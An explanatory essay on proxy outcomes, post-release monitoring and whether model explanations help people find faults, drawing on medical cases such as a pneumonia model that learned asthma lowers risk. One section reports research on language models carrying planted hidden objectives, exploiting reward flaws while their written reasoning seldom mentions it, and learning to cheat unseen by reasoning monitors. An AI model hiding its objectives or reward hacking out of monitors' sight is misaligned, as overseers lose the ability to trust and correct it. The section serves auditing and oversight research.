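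### Watching the system after release

Some mismatches arise only when people start using a system. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Alex Albright, which found that judges became more lenient overall, but that White defendants gained more than Black defendants with the same level of risk. At moderate risk, the short-term gain was 62% larger for White defendants. No test of the score's accuracy could have revealed this difference, because it came from how judges responded to the score.

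A clinic could track how often doctors follow its statin recommender, how many patients stop, what symptoms they report and how many go to hospital. Slow or rare harms are hard to detect this way. Among 1,000 patients with a five-year risk of 3%, about six a year will have a cardiovascular event. If the system raised that number by a quarter, the clinic would see one or two more events a year, which could easily be chance. But if 200 of the 1,000 usually stop their statin in the first year and 250 stop under the new system, the increase would be easy to notice.

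The clinic would still have to work out why patients stopped treatment, because a new guideline or a newspaper story about side effects could make them stop in the same month that the system arrives. If clinics receive the system in a random order, those still waiting for it serve as a comparison group each month. Continuing the comparison after the rollout would require keeping a few clinics on usual care.

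### If every outcome is a proxy, what does another one add?

A sceptic could object that all these methods only replace one proxy with another and never measure the goal itself. Refill records stand in for taking the pills, counts of chronic illnesses stand in for need, and even five-year survival leaves out quality of life.

Most evaluation measures are themselves proxies, though death and pain matter to people in themselves. Using several unrelated measures still helps, because a faulty system is unlikely to satisfy them all by accident. Suppose it has a 30% chance of passing any one check. If four checks are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, but if all four share a flaw, the chance may still be close to 30%. LDL, non-HDL cholesterol and the share of patients at goal come from the same blood samples, so they are hardly separate checks. A blood test, a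 telephone call about symptoms and a hospital admission record can all be wrong, but usually for different reasons.

Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds across several proxies and under different assumptions about how each proxy relates to the goal. Proxies lose some of their independence once developers train a system on them or managers pay bonuses for them, so an evaluator needs to keep at least a few out of both training and bonus schemes.

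Sound measures can also disagree because they capture different things people want. A recommender might prevent heart attacks while leaving more patients with sore muscles. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should treat disputes about what a concept means as disputes about values rather than hide them in the mathematics.

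## What can an explanation reveal, and what does it miss?

Developers can examine an explanation of a system's output before anyone takes a pill based on that output, without waiting for a trial or follow-up records. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are one way to make the effects of an incomplete specification visible. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, similarly infers that people ask for explanations when the formal objective doesn't match the real costs of using the model. He reasons that an accurate model would need no explanation if standard accuracy scores captured everything people cared about.

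Both works are essays, and neither tested whether people who see an explanation go on to find the gap.

### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

The best evidence for the claim comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

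Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that sent them home because of their low death rate would have withheld the treatment that kept the rate low.

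Testing on held-out data could not have exposed this fault, because the asthmatic patients in the test records had received the same intensive care. The doctors recognised the problem because they knew how dangerous asthma is without treatment and how hospitals handle it, neither of which was in the data.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could probably have corrected the asthma pattern, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

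Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia data with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log odds of death = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs.

Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at and redraw. Suppose a patient's risk is 10% before the model considers asthma. If asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure), the risk falls to 7.6%. If a doctor changes the contribution to +0.3, the risk rises to 13%.

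Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so they gave up no accuracy to make it readable. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier team had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

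The readable models revealed a dangerous fault before release, with little downside, when measuring accuracy had not revealed it. But they did not show the missing factor, intensity of treatment, which was not among the model's 46 inputs. It was noticed only because it made the apparent effect of a recorded factor, asthma, run in a direction that surprised the doctors, who then had to work out why.

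Whether the pattern was a fault also depended on whether a hospital or an insurer was using the model, which the graph does not show. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the model to predict the lower risk for asthmatic patients, because those patients would continue to receive intensive treatment.

Surprise is also an imperfect guide to a model's faults. The graph for age has small jumps in risk at about 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and that the second may reflect different treatment of the very old or be an artefact of the model. A reader can invent a reason for almost any jump, and is unlikely to question a curve that matches her beliefs.

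### What would a doctor see in the cholesterol case?

In the earlier invented example, a system wrongly recommends a strong statin (a 50% fall in LDL) over a moderate one (35%) because it assumes the patient will take every pill.

An explanation of that recommendation might list his LDL, the dose and his liver tests. These all matter, and the system did use them. But the list doesn't include whether he will take the drug, or show that this information is missing. His doctor will notice the omission only if she asks about adherence herself.

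Other forms of explanation might give her more reason to ask. The table compares four of them, with invented numbers.

| Form | What the doctor sees | What it reveals about adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | An average predicted fall of 40%, adjusted for starting LDL (+4), dose (+7) and age (−1) | Nothing, because only inputs receive a share |
| Readable global model | A graph for every input, with a fall of about 50% at the highest dose | The full list of inputs lacks adherence, if she checks |
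| Breakdown of the reward | LDL lowering: 50. No other parts | Only LDL counts, but not how the system arrived at 50 |
| Contrast with the rejected option | Strong statin 50%, moderate statin 35% | The choice rests on a 15-point difference, which unequal adherence could reverse |

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. If the clinic's refill records for a patient are among those inputs but the model gives them no weight, their share is zero, and software that displays only the largest contributions will leave them out. The doctor then cannot tell whether the model gave the records no weight or never received them.

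A readable global model lets a doctor look through all the inputs, provided there aren't too many. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so they explained individual predictions by showing the six terms that contributed most to a patient's risk. A doctor wouldn't read all 4,456 graphs to find out what was missing, but she could search them for the word "refill".

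A specialist may also find the graphs most reassuring when the assumption about adherence is worst. A system built on the assumption that patients take every pill will show cholesterol falling by about 50% on high-intensity statins, as she remembers from the trials. A system trained on records like those of the Californian study would show a fall of about 16%, which would surprise her and might well make her think of missed pills. The surprising graph would then come from the system that already takes adherence into account, whereas in the pneumonia case it came from the faulty model.

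A breakdown of the reward shows the system's objective rather than its inputs. If a system is rewarded only for lowering LDL, the breakdown has a single line, but a doctor can see from it that the system gives no weight to aching legs. When the reward is more complex, the breakdown can expose mistakes in the formula. For example, a year-by-year breakdown of the reward in Mason's model would show that the deduction for taking pills continues after a patient has stopped taking them.

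People may need help to use these breakdowns. In 2019 Andrew Anderson and colleagues showed 124 people an AI agent playing a simple strategy game. Those who saw both a breakdown of the expected rewards and a map of the screen areas that influenced the agent understood the agent better than those who saw neither. Neither display alone made a clear difference.

An explanation that contrasts the recommended drug with the rejected one seems the most promising way to reveal this fault. A doctor who remembers that her patient gave up a statin last year can ask whether cholesterol reductions of 50% and 35% are realistic for him. The display could also show that the moderate statin is better if he would take fewer than 70% as many strong pills as moderate ones, so she would only have to judge how his adherence to the two would compare. But a developer would add that line only after thinking of adherence,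 and could then fix the system itself.

Whatever form of explanation the doctor sees, she can test a suspicion about the system by editing the record. For example, she could add to the patient's history that the patient stopped taking two earlier statins, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the system probably ignores this evidence about adherence.

A system that learns from real blood tests but whose objective includes nothing else needs a different kind of explanation. The most useful one may be a plain statement of its label, such as "this score predicts LDL after one year". In the care-management algorithm, a list of the diagnoses behind a patient's score would have looked sensible without revealing the fault, which was the use of cost as the label.

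### Do explanations help people find faults?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The model appeared to use either two features of each apartment (number of bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.

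The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four versions and another 250 with no model. They estimated prices for ten ordinary apartments and then for two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more inclined to follow it on ordinary apartments, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two odd apartments.

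The two-feature version resembles the cholesterol case. Participants could see the number of bedrooms on the screen and that the formula did not include it, but this did not help them spot the mistake.

The later experiments suggest why. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw its formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also read a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the apartment itself. The participants were lay people recruited online, who knew far less about property than doctors know about patients. Even so, a clinic could follow the third experiment and ask doctors to choose a statin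 before showing them the system's choice.

The price formula was simple enough to print. For neural networks, researchers usually generate *post hoc* explanations, which describe a finished model's behaviour without making the model readable. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested three kinds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the one with the cholesterol example.

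The researchers deliberately built faulty image classifiers. In one task, a model estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of all children before puberty, so that a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. The other artefacts they used were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artefact to a new image switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

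An engineer who doesn't know about the tag will probably look at explanations for ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the explanations that faulty and sound models produced for images with no artefact. None of the methods could reliably distinguish the models. When the images contained the artefact, some methods could confirm that a model relied on a visible artefact, such as the tag, but reliance on the blur was harder to detect. Attribution maps also highlighted artefacts that a sound model had not used.

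They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible artefacts. No type of explanation helped people detect the fault without the warning. Only one type helped those who had been warned, and only when the artefact was visible. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

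The cholesterol fault could be harder to find than these, because a hospital tag is at least in the image, while the system may have no data on missed pills. But doctors know that patients miss pills, and few people would think of a hospital tag. A doctor who remembers that patients miss pills is like the participants who received a warning.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the negative result. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations distinguish faulty models from sound ones when the fault is unknown. It finds that explanations often contain much information about the fault, but in a form people cannot easily see. A program that compared thousands of explanations might therefore find a fault that a person would miss.

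In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a study in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. That difference could easily be due to chance. Highlighting part of an image is also a poor way to show that a model relies on age.

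In a smaller trial from 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six diagnostic cases. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI. Those whose advice had errors inserted in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no inserted errors. The trial did not compare advice with and without explanations, so it shows that doctors miss errors in a language model's advice but not whether an explanation makes this more or less likely.

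Researchers often ask clinicians which explanation they prefer, which is much easier than testing whether they find a fault. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) developed INTERPOLE, a method that uses records of doctors' decisions to infer what they seem to have believed at each visit. They applied it to visits by people in an Alzheimer's disease study. The method draws a patient as a point moving inside a triangle whose corners stand for normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and marks the regions where a doctor would order an MRI scan.

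Nine clinicians from four countries compared this display with others. All nine preferred the triangle to a table of tests and results, and seven preferred the marked regions to a reward function, which describes decisions by what the doctor seems to value. This is only weak evidence against showing reward breakdowns to doctors, because the rewards in the survey came from observing doctors rather than from a system's own objective.

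The survey asked which display best expressed a hypothesis that the researchers had stated. One clinician picked the triangle but added that the hypothesis was false. In this clinician's view, the scan had not made the diagnosis, because the patient's worsening score on a cognitive scale had already made the condition apparent. Guidelines recommend MRI to rule out other causes of impairment. The triangle doesn't represent those causes, so a scan that ruled one out would barely move the point. Hüyük and colleagues estimate from the same model that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary because they could hardly have changed the doctor's beliefs about the three states. If the clinician is right, some of those scans had a purpose that the explanation left out. The clinician noticed this by drawing on medical knowledge.

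### Hidden objectives and written reasoning in language models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, even when this made its answers worse for the user.

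Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had access to its training data and its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using tools that break the model's internal activity into more readable components.

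This is good evidence that skilled people with full access can find an objective that is present in a model. It is weaker evidence that they can find a missing consideration, because there may be nothing in the weights to find. The teams also knew that someone had planted something, and a clinic that buys a statin recommender has no such warning.

*AuditBench*, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, extends the exercise to 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Some tools gave useful results when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent identify the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, rather than tools that examined its internal workings.

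Many language models also explain their answers by writing out their reasoning first, but this reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where the reward had a flaw. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

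Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that an automated monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. However, if developers use such a monitor to penalize cheating during training, the model can learn to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that it reveals less about what the model is doing.

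A language model that advises on statins might explain its recommendation in terms of LDL and dose without mentioning adherence. The reader could not tell from this whether adherence had influenced the answer. Even if the explanation did mention adherence, adherence might not have affected the choice of drug. Changing the adherence information in the patient's history and asking the model again is a better test than reading the explanation.

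### Testing explanations at three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation, and researchers could test for the adherence gap in each.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no human subjects. Researchers could build one statin system that assumes perfect adherence and another that predicts adherence, then measure how much their explanations differ for ordinary patients. If the explanations are identical, no reader could tell from them which system assumes perfect adherence. Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for image classifiers.

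Many functionally grounded studies instead score an explanation by its *sparsity*, or how few inputs or terms it contains. Sparsity is itself a proxy for whether people can understand and use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate after experiments with people have supported them. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one explained through a few typical cases. In the apartment experiments, people could predict the model's output more easily with the shorter formula, but seeing a formula did not help them correct the model's mistakes.

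Optimising for sparsity could even hide the adherence gap. In the American military records, predicted adherence correlated at only 0.14 with the fall in cholesterol. A developer who kept only the ten most predictive inputs might well drop predicted adherence, and the explanation would look tidier.

*Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task. Lay participants could learn about two invented drugs and then say which one the system would recommend to a patient who had abandoned two earlier treatments, or what would have to change in his record for the system to choose the other drug. Someone who understands the faulty system should answer that abandoned treatments do not affect its choice. Hundreds of people could take part cheaply, but the question mentions abandoned treatments, so the test cannot show whether anyone would think of them unprompted.

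*Application-grounded* evaluation uses the people and the task the system is meant for. None of the experiments described here tested whether clinicians notice the adherence gap more often when they see an explanation. Researchers could give clinicians realistic patient records that contain clues, such as late refills or a note about aching legs. Every clinician would see the system's recommendation, and a randomly chosen group would also see one of the four forms of explanation. The instructions would not mention adherence. The researchers would compare how many clinicians in each group raised the problem or prescribed the milder drug.

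Some of the recommendations should come from a sound system, because an explanation that makes clinicians doubt every recommendation is no use. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, such as a note from a pharmacist. Another group could see no explanation but answer one question before prescribing: "What would make this advice wrong for this patient?" If the question worked as well as a graph, clinics could use it with any system. All the groups should have no more time than an ordinary appointment allows.

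Suppose 20% of clinicians notice the gap without an explanation, and researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. With the same power and false-positive rate as in the earlier calculations, each group needs

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.20² ≈ 78 clinicians.

Comparing four forms of explanation with no explanation would require about 390 clinicians, fewer than Jabbour and colleagues recruited. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would require about 290 clinicians in each of the five groups, or 1,450 in all.

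The researchers would have to record prescriptions as well as comments. A clinician might write that the patient is unlikely to keep taking the strong statin, but still prescribe it because the system recommended it.
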